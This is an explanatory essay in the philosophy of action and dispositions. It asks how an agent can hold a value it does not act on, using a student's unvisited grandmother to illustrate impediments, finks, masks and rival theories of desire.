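# Why an agent can hold a value without acting on it

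## What it means to hold a value

In the philosophy of action, an agent is anything that acts for a purpose, such as a person, a magpie or perhaps a computer program. Agents often care about something yet do nothing about it. Moral philosophers have long discussed one form of this gap, weakness of will, but ignorance, inability, bad luck and more urgent concerns can also cause it. The gap matters when judging what an agent cares about from its behavior, because an agent that doesn't act may lack the relevant value, or may hold it but be kept from acting on it.

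Suppose a student says she values her grandmother's company but has not visited since her grandmother moved to a care home that no bus reaches. She may not know the visiting hours. She may be unable to drive, or she may have driven there and found the road closed. She may be able to go but keep putting it off, or she may have exams that matter more to her this month. Each of these is an impediment, meaning anything that keeps an agent's value from showing in what it does. She may also not care about her grandmother's company and say she does only because people expect it, in which case there is no value to impede.

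A value, then, is something an agent cares about for its own sake, and which gives some weight to options that promote it. That weight can be small, so the student can value the company and still rank a dozen things above it. The thing valued doesn't have to be good. Smith (1989) discusses theories that analyse the worth of an action or outcome as a disposition to take a favourable attitude towards it under suitable conditions, but what a particular agent cares about, wisely or not, is a separate question. An agent can also care about something both for its own sake and for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. The student may likewise value the company for its own sake and also enjoy the cake.

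A goal is a state of affairs an agent is set to bring about, such as being at the care home at three on Saturday. It may express a value, or someone may have assigned it. If the student's mother sends her there with a parcel, she has the same goal but may not care about the company. Desire is the broadest of these words. According to PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, philosophers often use it for any state of mind that motivates. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is supposed to get the world to match it. The student's wish to know the visiting hours is a desire in this sense but not one of her values, since she wants the information only as a means.

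### Wanting and valuing

People can want what they do not value. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no good in the injury, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. Watson thinks such cases are rare. More often, a person sees some good in what she wants, but wants it more strongly than her own ranking of its worth would support. "What she most wants" can therefore mean either what she desires most strongly or what she ranks highest.

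The difference between wanting and valuing lies in where the want comes from, not in what it is for. One of Watson's examples is a person who feels compunction about moving away from the family purely because of upbringing, and whose own judgement does not support the feeling. The student might similarly feel drawn to the care home every weekend but, on reflection, see nothing worthwhile in the visits. Watson would say that she wants to go but does not value going, although her visits would look like those of a granddaughter who loves the company.

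Watson identifies a person's values with the ends and principles that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. He calls these values her valuational system. Combined with her factual beliefs, they yield judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system consists of whatever moves her to act. The two systems overlap a good deal, but they can differ, and when they do she may act intentionally and still fail to get what she most values because her own will stands in the way.

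Watson developed this distinction partly in response to Frankfurt, who in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) located what is most a person's own in second-order volitions, which are wants about which of one's wants should lead to action. Watson replied that these are still only wants. An agent might not care which of them prevails, and adding higher-order wants only adds more wants to the conflict. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects similarly that unless Watson can give reasons for trusting a person's judgements of worth, he has moved the regress from desires to values without ending it. This is a serious objection to any account of why values should have authority over desires, but it does little to weaken the distinction itself, which the squash player example is enough to support.

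Watson's account is too narrow for this report, because it makes sense to ask whether a dog or an infant has a value that it does not show. Watson doubts that animals have a valuational system, and he admits that even for most people an articulate conception of the good is something of a fiction. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for an agent with no second-order volitions, which includes very young children and all non-human animals with desires. He observed that a wanton may also fail to act on a desire, because it lacks the opportunity, has conflicting desires, or deliberation intervenes. The definition of value given above therefore requires neither a valuational system nor an articulate conception of the good, only caring and some weight. It keeps two of Watson's points: a passing urge is not yet a value, and the strength of an urge does not measure how much the agent cares.

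Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good*, argues that desiring a thing, valuing it and believing it good are almost the same. On his view, having any of these attitudes means living in a certain way, with tendencies to choose some things, regret others and celebrate others, and roughly the same tendencies make it true that a person has each attitude. He allows that the attitudes sometimes partly diverge, and Watson, who distinguishes valuing from desiring, concedes that people's values must considerably influence what motivates them. The two disagree largely about how much weight to give the cases where the attitudes diverge. Both connect valuing to what a person would do, and Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, report that many scholars agree that valuing something entails having various dispositions.

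### Desire as a tendency to act

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, which a thing can have without ever showing it. The most widely held theory of desire rests on this notion. Its starting point is a remark by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, that the primitive sign of wanting "is trying to get". As a definition the remark would fail at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines Janet, who has a sudden craving for a yellow mango when there are none in the house and who does not feel like going to the shop. She wants a mango and is not trying to get one. The natural repair is to define desire by the tendency and leave the trying out:

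*An agent desires p when it has a disposition to act so as to bring p about.*

This simple version lets in too much. A woman who stutters has a disposition to act in a way that produces stuttering, and she does not desire to stutter. It also lets in too little. Suppose the student has the wrong address for the care home, so that every effort she would make leads to the wrong building. She has no tendency to do what would in fact bring about a visit, but she plainly wants one. A second version, which brings in the agent's beliefs, deals with both:

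*An agent desires p when it has a disposition to take whatever actions it believes likely to bring p about.*

Michael Smith is the philosopher most closely associated with this form. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and later work, he defended the view that motivation requires a desire paired with a belief about means. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the role he gives desire in the mind as a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. According to the notes, such dispositions are clearly connected to statements about what a person would do in other circumstances, although the two are probably not identical.

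The fact that the student isn't trying to see her grandmother doesn't refute the claim that she wants to. The definition concerns what she would do, other things being equal, given beliefs about how to do it. She could have that tendency while being asleep, wanting something else more, or having no idea which action would help. To refute the claim, one has to show that she would still stay at home if she knew the visiting hours, had a car and an open road, and had nothing better to do.

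On Watson's account, to value something is in part to want it in the appropriate circumstances. If a person in those circumstances never felt any inclination to act on a supposed value, that would count against her having it. This test depends on which circumstances count as appropriate. If we add a new condition every time a student fails to visit someone whose company she supposedly values, the claim that she values it loses its content.

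The version that involves belief also has counterexamples. Dennis Stampe describes a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. That belief disposes him to serve that way, although he has no desire to double fault. People also seem to desire things that no action could secure, such as never having been born, and *Whimsical Desires* (2007) argues from such cases that desiring need not involve any disposition to act. Rival theories explain desire in terms of pleasure, attention or learning instead. These cases count against the claim that desire is nothing more than a disposition to act, but not against the more modest claim that someone who wants something her own actions could bring about, such as a visit to a care home, will normally be disposed to act.

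Most of the time, a value plays no active part in a person's thinking. Philosophers call a desire occurrent when it is playing some part in a person's mind at the moment, and standing when it is not. During a chemistry lecture, the student's desire to see her grandmother is a standing one. It becomes occurrent when she passes an old woman in a coat like her grandmother's and thinks of Saturday. A person can have an occurrent desire without acting on it, as when she longs for bed while getting up and making breakfast. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real and that a "standing desire" is a mere disposition to produce them. The encyclopedia replies that standing desires help explain what people notice and feel. Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen and is pleased because she already wanted to try new teas. By the same reasoning, the student still holds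 her value during the lecture, and it would explain why the name of her grandmother's village on a road sign catches her eye.

### Values in a learner

A learner is an agent whose values, beliefs and skills come from experience or training, possibly at different times. People are learners in this sense. Some of their desires, such as those for pleasure or food, may be innate, but nobody is born wanting a particular hockey team to win.

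An agent can acquire values, skills and beliefs in any order, so a learner may hold a value before it has the skill or belief needed to act on it. At four, the student already loved her grandmother's company but could not cross the city to visit her. Someone who inferred from her conduct that she did not care would have mistaken a missing skill for a missing value. At seventeen she learned to drive and began to visit, and an observer who saw only that change might have wrongly concluded that she had just started to care. An agent can also have a skill long before it wants to use it for anything.

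An agent has to represent what it values in terms of its own picture of the world, and that picture changes as the agent learns. *Values*, a reference page on agent foundations (the general theory of what agents are), points out that some changes may leave the old values with no sensible translation into the new picture. It calls this an ontological crisis. For example, a small child may not separate her grandmother from the kitchen where they always met. When the house is sold, it is not obvious what she was attached to, and learning more about the world does not by itself settle the question.

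### A frame for the impediments

To keep the versions of the student's case apart, it helps to separate an agent's goal from the constraints on the agent. *Goal-directedness*, a forum post on agent foundations, shows what goes wrong when we explain behaviour by a goal alone. If a wasp flies into a sugar-water trap and drowns, "the wasp wants to be in the trap" predicts its behaviour better than "the wasp wants sugar". Likewise, a weak chess player who usually loses appears to be trying to lose. The post avoids these conclusions by explaining behaviour by a goal together with three kinds of constraint: imperfect reasoning, limited knowledge and inaccurate beliefs.

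The frame that follows is this reference's own, and it serves only as a way of keeping accounts. An agent has beliefs *b*, a set of available actions *A*, and values, each with a weight *w*. A planner *P*, the procedure by which the agent gets from these to a choice, picks an action from *A*. For each action *a* there is a score:

score(*a*) = *w*₁ × *v*₁(*a*, *b*) + *w*₂ × *v*₂(*a*, *b*) + …

*v*₁(*a*, *b*) is how much action *a* would further the first value, given the agent's beliefs *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1. A sound planner picks the action with the highest score, but an unsound one may pick another. To hold a value is to give it a weight above zero. The weights have to be numbers, not just a ranking, because actions have uncertain results. An agent that knows only that good is better than neutral and neutral is better than bad cannot tell whether a chance of the good outcome is worth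 the risk of the bad one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the student gives her grandmother's company a weight of 3, her exam results a weight of 5 and rest a weight of 1. Visiting her grandmother would fully serve the first value, and an afternoon on the sofa would fully serve her value of rest. Early in the term, an afternoon of study adds little to her exam results, say a tenth of what it could add just before the exams.

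| Saturday | What differs | Visit | Study | Rest | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impediment | nothing | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | visits |
| Does not know the hours | *b*: she gives herself one chance in five of getting in | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | rests |
| Cannot drive | *A*: no visit available | – | 0.5 | 1 | rests |
| Road closed | *A*: no visit available | – | 0.5 | 1 | turns back, rests |
| Keeps putting it off | *P*: does not pick the highest score | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | rests |
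| Exams next week | *w*: results outweigh company | 3 | 5 | 1 | studies |
| Does not care | *w*: company has weight 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | rests |

The weight on her grandmother's company is 3 in every row except the last. Missing knowledge changes *b*, while inability and outside circumstance both shrink *A*. Irrationality lies in *P*. Priority concerns the weights. If company had a weight of 5 and results a weight of 3, she would visit even in the week before the exams.

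Older accounts of human failure fit these slots fairly well. Watson remarks that for Socrates only ignorance and limited power separated people from a being that always does what it judges best. In these terms, Socrates allows faults in *b* and *A* but none in *P*. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, ranks agents by how well they do what they have reason to do, and those lower down have fewer skills, know less, or are less rational about means and ends. Smith rightly leaves priority off this list, since the student who studies for her exams has not fallen short in anything.

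Some cases are hard to assign to a single slot. Not knowing how to drive could count as a gap in *b* or in *A*. If she stays home because she wrongly believes the road is closed, the fault is in *b*, even though a real closure would have had the same effect. If she could find the visiting hours in a minute and never looks, her ignorance may itself result from procrastination, or from a weight lower than she supposes. *Goal-directedness* similarly warns that its own headings tend to overlap when made exact. For example, an agent that reasons badly will also estimate probabilities poorly.

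The line between the planner *P* and the weight *w* is the hardest to draw. A parent's readiness to act for a child's good may vary with mood and sleepiness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to changes in how effectively the desire can influence action, not in how much the parent wants the child to do well. By that reasoning, a tired student who stays on the sofa still has a weight of 3 on her grandmother's company, but her planner works badly when she is tired. Someone who watched her stay there every Saturday for a year could equally explain her behavior by a planner that works well and a weight of one half.

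## Values as tendencies that can be blocked

A student who spends a year of Saturdays on the sofa can still care about her grandmother's company only if caring can go a year without showing. Dispositions can go unshown in this way. A glass that sits in a cupboard and never breaks is still fragile. Philosophers have long asked what makes it true that a thing has a disposition it never displays, mostly using examples such as glasses, wires and poisons. Their results apply to values to the extent that a value is, or at least brings with it, a tendency to act. Alvarez, in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, reports a common view that desires explain actions just as dispositions generally explain what they lead to, but then examines an important way in which desires seem to differ from the dispositions of inanimate things. Ashwell (2014), by contrast, suggests that recent work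 on dispositions may undermine some of the assumptions behind the objections to tying desire to action.

The obvious account of a disposition is a conditional. A fragile thing is one that would break if struck, and an irascible man is one who would become angry if provoked. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this the simple conditional analysis and puts it in general form:

*Something x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r, were it to undergo s at t.*

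In the student's case, the response is a visit to the care home, and the stimulus is her seeing a way to get there on a day when she has nothing better to do. On the simple analysis, which Lewis states only to reject, she has the tendency on a given Saturday if and only if she would visit if the stimulus occurred that day.

### Finks

The philosopher C. B. Martin devised the first counterexamples, which circulated by word of mouth for years before he published them. People and things can gain or lose dispositions. Glassblowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, and peace and quiet can make an irritable man less irritable. Since anything might remove a disposition, the stimulus that would normally trigger it might do so.

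Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a machine attached to an electrical wire. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose the wire is dead, but the machine would make it live the instant a conductor touched it. The wire would then conduct if touched, although it currently lacks the disposition to. On a reverse cycle, the machine would make a live wire go dead the instant a conductor touched it, so the wire has the disposition but would not conduct. Having the disposition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the conditional "if touched, the wire would conduct" to be true. *Minkish dispositions* notes that writers disagree about which case is the "fink" and which the "reverse fink". Here "fink" covers both.

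Lewis points out that many dispositions take time to produce their response, because something has to build up first, such as tiny cracks or vexation. A fink can therefore stop the process partway. If the response is a current that lasts long enough to electrocute someone, a fast circuit-breaker is a fink. This answers someone who might object that the timing makes the example incoherent. On that objection, if the machine takes a moment to work, the current should flow while the live wire and the conductor are together. If the machine takes no time at all, the case involves a kind of instantaneous causation so strange that nobody's intuitions about it count for much.

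A visit also takes time. Suppose the student's brother wants their grandmother to himself. If his sister ever sets out, he plans to ring her with a story about their grandmother vile and convincing enough to destroy her affection before she is halfway there. He has never had to make the call, so she still values her grandmother's company, although she would turn back if she ever tried to visit. The opposite case is a granddaughter who doesn't value her grandmother's company now but would visit if she had the chance, because her grandmother would ring to offer her a lift and win her over within a minute.

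### Masks and antidotes

Other interferers leave the disposition alone and block its effect. In Mark Johnston's example, protective packing would keep a fragile glass from breaking if someone struck it, but the glass itself is unchanged. Johnston calls this kind of interferer a mask. Alexander Bird calls it an "antidote", and his typical case is a person who swallows a poison with its antidote and survives, though the poison is as deadly as ever. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, treat the two terms as synonyms and use two ways of protecting a house from the fire in its fireplace to show how a mask differs from a fink. A sprinkler that comes on when the fire gets too hot is a fink, because it puts out the fire and so removes the fire's disposition to burn the house down. Steel plates that drop into place around the fireplace are a mask, because they keep the fire from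 spreading without making it burn less fiercely.

For the student, a receptionist with orders to turn her away plays the role of the packing. An antidote would be a cold remedy that she takes before the journey and that makes her sleep through her stop. She cares just as much in both cases. Turyn argues in *On dispositional masks* that we need the distinction between finks and masks to explain and predict what things do. When a disposition is finked, the best explanation of its failure is that the thing lost the disposition, while a mask interrupts a causal chain that would otherwise have been completed. If the receptionist gets new orders, the student will visit next week, unless her brother has already made his call.

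A mask can also be partial. Turyn points out that a lid on a cup of tea keeps in most of the heat but not all of it, and that a glass in thin bubble wrap may break anyway. A bad back might likewise cut the student's visits from a whole afternoon to twenty minutes. But a tendency that shows only some of the time need not be masked. A fair coin that lands heads also had a tendency to land tails, and nothing masked it. Similarly, a granddaughter who visits on one free Saturday in three may just have a tendency of about that strength.

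A disposition can also have mimics, which produce its usual effect without it. Handfield and Bird describe an iron cooking pot with a grenade attached that would go off if anyone struck the pot. The pot would break, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a grandson whose mother pays him for each visit to his grandparents may go without valuing the visits.

### Lewis's repair

Lewis thought that a better conditional could deal with finks. When a fragile glass breaks, the blow and some property of the glass, such as its molecular structure, cause the breaking together. He calls that property the causal basis of the disposition. A finkish disposition is one whose basis would disappear under test, so the remedy is to ask what would happen if the basis stayed. Slightly simplified, his repaired analysis is:

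*x is disposed at t to give r to s if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s at t and kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to give r.*

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has in itself, whatever its surroundings. Lewis requires B to be intrinsic because of cases like Willie's. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother, since its basis is in the brother. Lewis also requires B to help cause the response, which rules out irrelevant properties such as the colour of the glass. His full version adds that B must be everything the object itself contributes to the cause. Otherwise, a glass with only half of what makes for fragility would already count as fragile if it would gain the other half when struck.

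The repair gives the right result for the student and her brother. If the student kept whatever in her makes up her affection throughout the journey, she would arrive, so she has the tendency now. The granddaughter whom a phone call would win over has no such basis yet, so she lacks the tendency.

Masks are still counterexamples to the repaired analysis. The packed glass keeps its structure when struck but doesn't break, so the analysis wrongly implies that it isn't disposed to break when struck. Schlosser makes the same point in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* with a sorcerer who would coat a fragile glass with something protective at the moment of the blow. The analysis fails in these cases because it only holds the disposition's basis fixed, and a mask leaves the basis unchanged.

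Lewis's answer was to describe the stimulus more carefully. Poison is disposed to kill someone who takes it without the antidote, so taking both is not the relevant stimulus. He suspected that the difference between this approach and talking of masks might be only a matter of book-keeping. Choi and Gundersen use the same method to defend the simple analysis against finks as well as masks. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, not simply when struck.

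This is a problem for Lewis, who held that two things exactly alike in themselves must have the same dispositions, because an unpacked twin of the glass is plainly disposed to break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes the tension. Turyn adds that nobody could finish the list of exclusions, because endlessly many things can mask a disposition. Turyn also says that if the laws of nature leave some outcomes to chance, even a perfectly specific disposition may fail to show. A general clause such as "unless something interferes" shortens the list but may make the claim empty, since anything will break when struck unless something prevents it from breaking.

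Manley and Wasserman avoid the list by counting cases. On their account, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of all the fully described situations in which the stimulus occurs. The packed glass is fragile because it would break in enough of them. This account suits values rather well. Across all the free Saturdays the student might have, with roads open or closed and receptionists helpful or unhelpful, she would reach her grandmother on a good share, so one blocked Saturday does not count for much. However, there are infinitely many such situations, and there is no settled way to weigh them or compare their numbers. Still, people already do something like this when they judge a friend's affections, and they give little weight to a weekend when a flood kept the friend from visiting.

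### Which impediments are masks

A mask can prevent a response only if the stimulus occurs. On the action-based definition, the stimulus for a desire is the agent's belief that some action would help. If the student thinks that nothing would help, the stimulus is absent, so her desire isn't masked. Similarly, the cupboard doesn't mask the glass's fragility merely because no one has struck the glass there.

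Where the student's impediments occur also depends on whether the response we mean is setting out or arriving.

| Saturday | Tendency to set out when she sees a way | Tendency to arrive when she sets out |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the hours | not triggered | not triggered |
| Cannot drive, and knows it | not triggered | missing |
| Road closed, and she does not know | shows | masked |
| Keeps putting it off | masked from inside, if at all | not triggered |
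| Exams next week | outweighed | not triggered |
| Does not care | missing | there, but not triggered |

The last row shows that the right-hand column doesn't depend on caring, since a granddaughter with a car and no affection would still arrive if she set out. The left-hand column is the one that matters for the student's values, and several impediments that seem to block a value don't block anything in that column. The closed road stops the visit, but by then she has driven ten miles, so she has already acted fully on her tendency to set out. Not knowing the hours means only that the tendency isn't triggered. If she thinks she has a one in five chance of getting in, she doesn't think the trip is likely to work, and someone who wanted to visit might well stay at home.

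An impediment can be a mask even when nothing triggers the tendency. Turyn observes that bubble wrap masks the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. Similarly, the student may not know the visiting hours, and a receptionist may also be waiting to turn her away. Someone who tells her the hours will then discover that the receptionist stops her too.

When something else takes priority, it is harder to tell whether a tendency has been blocked. If a student's tendency is to visit her grandmother when she has nothing better to do, exam week doesn't block it, because the condition isn't met. But someone who gives up a visit to study often feels the pull of both. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, complained that philosophers had overlooked the possibility that a person's behavioural dispositions conflict. *Conflicts of Desire* contrasts this possibility with the view that mental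 states may conflict while the accompanying behavioural dispositions do not. It argues that being torn between two desires gives us reason to think that the dispositions conflict too. On that account, the student's tendency to visit operates throughout exam week but is outweighed by her tendency to study. This seems the better description of a student who keeps looking at her car keys. The conditional description fits a student who doesn't think of her grandmother until her last exam is over, though she too still holds the value.

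### Interferers inside the agent

Putting things off is the only impediment in the table that would be a mask within the student herself, and philosophers disagree about whether such masks can exist. Lewis allowed for something close to them. He accepted that a glass might have one property that would make it break if struck and another that would remove the first in time to prevent the break, so that the glass is disposed to break and also disposed not to.

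Randolph Clarke argues that something internal to a person can block that person's powers. One of his examples is a strong man who acquires an intrinsic property that would drain his strength whenever he touched a heavy object. Another is a game of American football Clarke played when he was eight or nine. He broke free with the ball, ran for the goal as fast as he could, and dropped it before he got there. Clarke thinks that he had the power to score and that his own liability to drop the ball masked it.

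Sungho Choi replies that this way of talking leads to absurd dispositions. Kittle (2015) sets out Choi's argument in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. Aluminium has the kind of structure that disposes metals to rust, but its surface quickly forms a dense layer of oxide that keeps out further oxygen, so it does not rust. If Clarke is right about the strong man, it seems we should say that aluminium is disposed to rust and masks its own disposition. We should also say that a healthy bird is disposed to fall out of the sky because it has weight, and that its ability to fly masks this disposition. Choi finds both conclusions absurd and denies that anything internal to a thing can block its dispositions. Clarke answers that we need not treat all the cases alike, but Choi wants a principle that separates them.

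Kittle argues that a stimulus and a response do not pick out a single disposition until the circumstances are specified. A metallurgist testing metal rods at 10 to 20 kelvin may find that a rod is disposed to break when dropped, then say in her kitchen that the same rod is not, without contradicting herself. Similarly, a bird can have the ability to fly and still be disposed to fall in a vacuum. Dispositions also differ in how reliably the response has to follow. If having the ability to fly means that a bird would fly in at least 90 per cent of cases, it can also be disposed to fall in the same circumstances only if falling in 10 per cent of cases or fewer is enough for that disposition. A boy might count as disposed to score if he would score on 30 per cent of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would drop it on 20 per cent. He can have both dispositions, and on some runs his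 tendency to drop the ball will mask his tendency to score.

The student, too, could both care about someone's company and be a procrastinator. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that caring about someone's company partly means being disposed to visit on at least three free Saturdays in ten, and that a procrastinator puts off what she means to do on at least two in ten. A student who meets both descriptions has the value and an inner mask that sometimes keeps her from acting on it.

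Choi (2017), in *Against Intrinsic Interferers*, replies that Kittle's distinction fails and that no workable alternative is in sight. Turyn reports that Choi explains the dropped ball differently. On his account, the runner had a probabilistic disposition to score, like the coin's disposition to land tails, and it did not manifest on this occasion, so nothing need have masked it. Turyn accepts this for the football case but thinks drunkenness is a better candidate for an inner mask, since it is a state of the person that interferes with capacities she otherwise has. *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions* proposes a new test for inner finks, intended to handle Choi's examples, and Choi (2019), in *Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks*, describes the debate as ongoing.

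It seems hard to deny that a temporary inner state can block a value, whether or not we call that state an interferer. We don't think the student stops caring about her grandmother while she is drunk. Choi can agree, because he can say that she is disposed to visit when sober and keeps that disposition while drunk. He has more trouble with the procrastinator. He can say that she is disposed to visit when she isn't putting things off, but she almost always is, and someone who would go only if she were a different sort of person may seem to have no tendency to go. Clarke's view has the opposite weakness, because it lets us credit her with a value because of what she would do on Saturdays when she isn't putting things off, even if those Saturdays are very rare.

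### An impediment that never lifts

Handfield and Bird press this difficulty in a debate about arithmetic. Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, asked what makes it true that a person who adds is following the ordinary rule for "plus". A different rule, "quus", gives the same answers when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added larger numbers, their behaviour fits both rules. One possible answer is that the person is disposed to say 125 when asked for 68 plus 57. The objection is that people make slips, and some numbers are too long to hold in mind, so nobody is disposed to give the right answer to every sum. C. B. Martin and John Heil replied that people are disposed to add correctly, and that finks and masks account for the wrong answers.

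Handfield and Bird accept this where the interference comes from outside, as when a loud noise makes someone forget to carry a digit. Poor memory and a tendency to daydream are different because they are lasting traits of the person. They illustrate the difference with two milk drinkers. Joon is lactose intolerant, and he avoids discomfort by mixing lactase, the enzyme that breaks down lactose, into his drink. He is still intolerant, but the enzyme masks it. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and we would say that he isn't lactose intolerant, not that he has an intolerance with a built-in mask.

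Michael Fara argued that some inner masks leave the disposition in place. If lemons give a person stomach ache, and he drinks milk before eating one, he is still disposed to get stomach ache from lemons. But Fara conceded that a lasting change, such as surgery on the digestive tract, would remove the disposition. Handfield and Bird are not sure he is right even about the milk, but they grant it. They conclude that if an interferer is inside a thing and relatively permanent, the thing does not have the disposition.

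Suppose a learner's impediment is permanent. She came to love her grandmother's company at four. At six, after a bad stay in hospital, she developed a dread of any building that looks like one. For the rest of her life, the dread stops her from setting out whenever she sees a way to visit her grandmother's care home. Handfield and Bird's reasoning implies that she has no more tendency to visit the home than Jim has to suffer from milk.

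The argument casts doubt on her tendency to visit only if the lifelong impediment is inside her and stops her even when she sees a way to go. If the care home were on an island that no boat ever reached, the obstacle would be permanent but outside her. If she never learned to read a timetable, the gap would be permanent and inside her, but it would keep the tendency from being triggered rather than mask it. She could still have the tendency, just as a glass kept in a cupboard for a thousand years is still fragile.

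Even there, the argument removes less than it seems to. The tendency to visit the care home is one of many that go with caring about her grandmother's company. She may also ring every evening, ask her cousins for news, and run to the door when someone brings her grandmother home for Christmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions says that most metaphysicians allow for "multi-track" dispositions, which can show themselves in several ways. Fragility, for example, may show in response to a blow, a twist or a shake. If a value is multi-track, a permanent dread of hospitals removes the tendency to visit but leaves the others.

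"Permanent" is also ambiguous when applied to a learner. If it means that her dread in fact lasts all her life, then whether she has the tendency at seventeen depends on whether a good therapist cures her at thirty, and it is odd for a present tendency to depend on a later event. If it means that the dread is hard to remove, then permanence comes in degrees, and presumably so does the loss of the tendency. Handfield and Bird's phrase "relatively permanent" suggests the second reading.

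Handfield and Bird also have a reply to anyone who insists that the tendency and its permanent mask can exist together. A person who is bad at carrying digits would then have one disposition to give the right answer to a sum and another to give the wrong one. We would have to explain why the first shows which rule he is following and the second is only a flaw. They call this the privileging problem, and it also arises for the learner. We can say that she values her grandmother's company and dread interferes, or that she values her grandmother's company except in places like hospitals and nothing interferes. She would treat the care home the same way on both accounts.

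Treating the affection and the dread as separate parts of her may not solve the problem. In a pocket calculator, the processor does the adding, while the screen and memory limit how long the numbers can be, so perhaps only the processor follows the rule. Handfield and Bird doubt that this kind of division settles much. A part of the brain has lasting flaws of its own, and without the memory it needs, it may do little that resembles adding. We would also need a reason for picking out that part rather than a larger one. They do not claim that the problem has no solution, and they mention evolution as a possible source of one.

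The learner's history may help more than Saul's did. She loved her grandmother for two years before the dread began, and the dread keeps her out of buildings that have nothing to do with her grandmother. This is a reason to count the love and the dread as two things rather than one oddly shaped value. A version of the action-based theory also appeals to history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, Millikan and Papineau hold that a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce certain actions, whether or not it now disposes the agent to perform them. A state can have a function it never carries out, so on this version a permanent inner mask need not destroy a desire. The drawback is that what an agent wants today depends partly on how it came to be built as it is.

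### Values without a tendency to act

Suppose the impediment prevents her from ever acting at all. Some philosophers think she would still have the same values, because a desire is not a tendency to act. Their theories are about desire in general, and a value would be one kind of desire.

On the pleasure-based theory, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson defends a version of this theory. He holds that a state of mind can be about something only if it involves consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. He also asks us to imagine creatures that can feel but have no dispositions to act, such as people with certain brain injuries or imaginary beings born unable to act. It seems that they would still want the things that would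 please them. On this theory, a granddaughter in that condition who was glad to hear her grandmother's voice and sorry when it faded would truly want her grandmother's company, even though she had no disposition to seek it.

The main objection is that pleasure looks like an effect of desire. The granddaughter is glad because she is getting something she wanted, and if her wanting causes her gladness, the two must be distinct. Carolyn Morillo has tried to support the theory with findings about the brain. She identifies pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system, and since this release, together with beliefs, gives rise to action, she concludes that it is desire. But rats that have lost their reward systems can apparently still enjoy tastes, which suggests that dopamine release is one cause of pleasure and not pleasure itself. The theory also doesn't solve the problem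 of inner masks. A disposition to feel can be blocked just as a disposition to act can, for instance by a depression so deep that the person takes pleasure in nothing. If the depression never lifted, Handfield and Bird's argument would apply to pleasure as it did to action.

Good-based theories date back at least to the view, often credited to Socrates, that wanting something is just believing it good. On this view, an agent that never acts can have any number of desires, because it can still hold such beliefs. But David Lewis showed that the idea leads to inconsistency within a familiar form of decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. Rational agents revise their beliefs and desires differently, so a desire cannot always match a belief about goodness as the evidence changes. Several philosophers have since defended other formulations, and some doubt that decision theory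 captures the right notion of desire.

Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid Lewis's argument by replacing belief with appearance. On their version, to desire something is for it to appear good, much as a face in a crowd may look like Mikhail Gorbachev's regardless of whose face the observer believes it is. So a person can believe that an early night would be good without wanting one, because the idea doesn't appeal to her. Things could still appear good to an agent that never acts. One objection is that rats seem to want to get away from cats, though it is doubtful that they represent anything as good. If rats can have desires without such appearances, it is unclear why people should need them. The theory also fits poorly with Watson's squash player, though it does better as an account of valuing in Watson's sense.

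The learning-based theory starts from a process that many animals share. In reward-based learning, certain outcomes count as rewards, and the system changes so that whatever led to them becomes more likely in future. Fred Dretske proposed that an agent's desires determine which outcomes play that part. Timothy Schroeder built this into a full theory:

*To desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning.*

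Schroeder agrees with Morillo that a single brain system, the one that releases dopamine, underlies the familiar effects of desire on action and feeling. He thinks the system's output is a learning signal and that pleasure is one of its effects. On his view, the student values her grandmother's company if, among other things, an afternoon with her strengthens the habits that led to it. This process would be the value itself rather than a sign of it.

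This theory goes furthest in separating values from action. A creature that could neither move nor feel would still have desires if it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. It might want sunny days without any tendency to bring them about, enjoy them or mind the clouds. Critics find this hard to accept because we ordinarily know desire through what people do and feel, not through reward signals. Schroeder's defenders can reply that desire is a natural kind, a category that science discovers, and that it may exist without its usual signs. One clear advantage of the theory is that it explains how the tired student in the previous section can desire something as strongly as ever while the desire's influence on her Saturdays rises and falls, since learning is distinct from its effects on conduct. An awkward consequence is that the definition, read literally, implies that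 an agent that has permanently stopped learning has no desires, even if it goes on acting as it did before.

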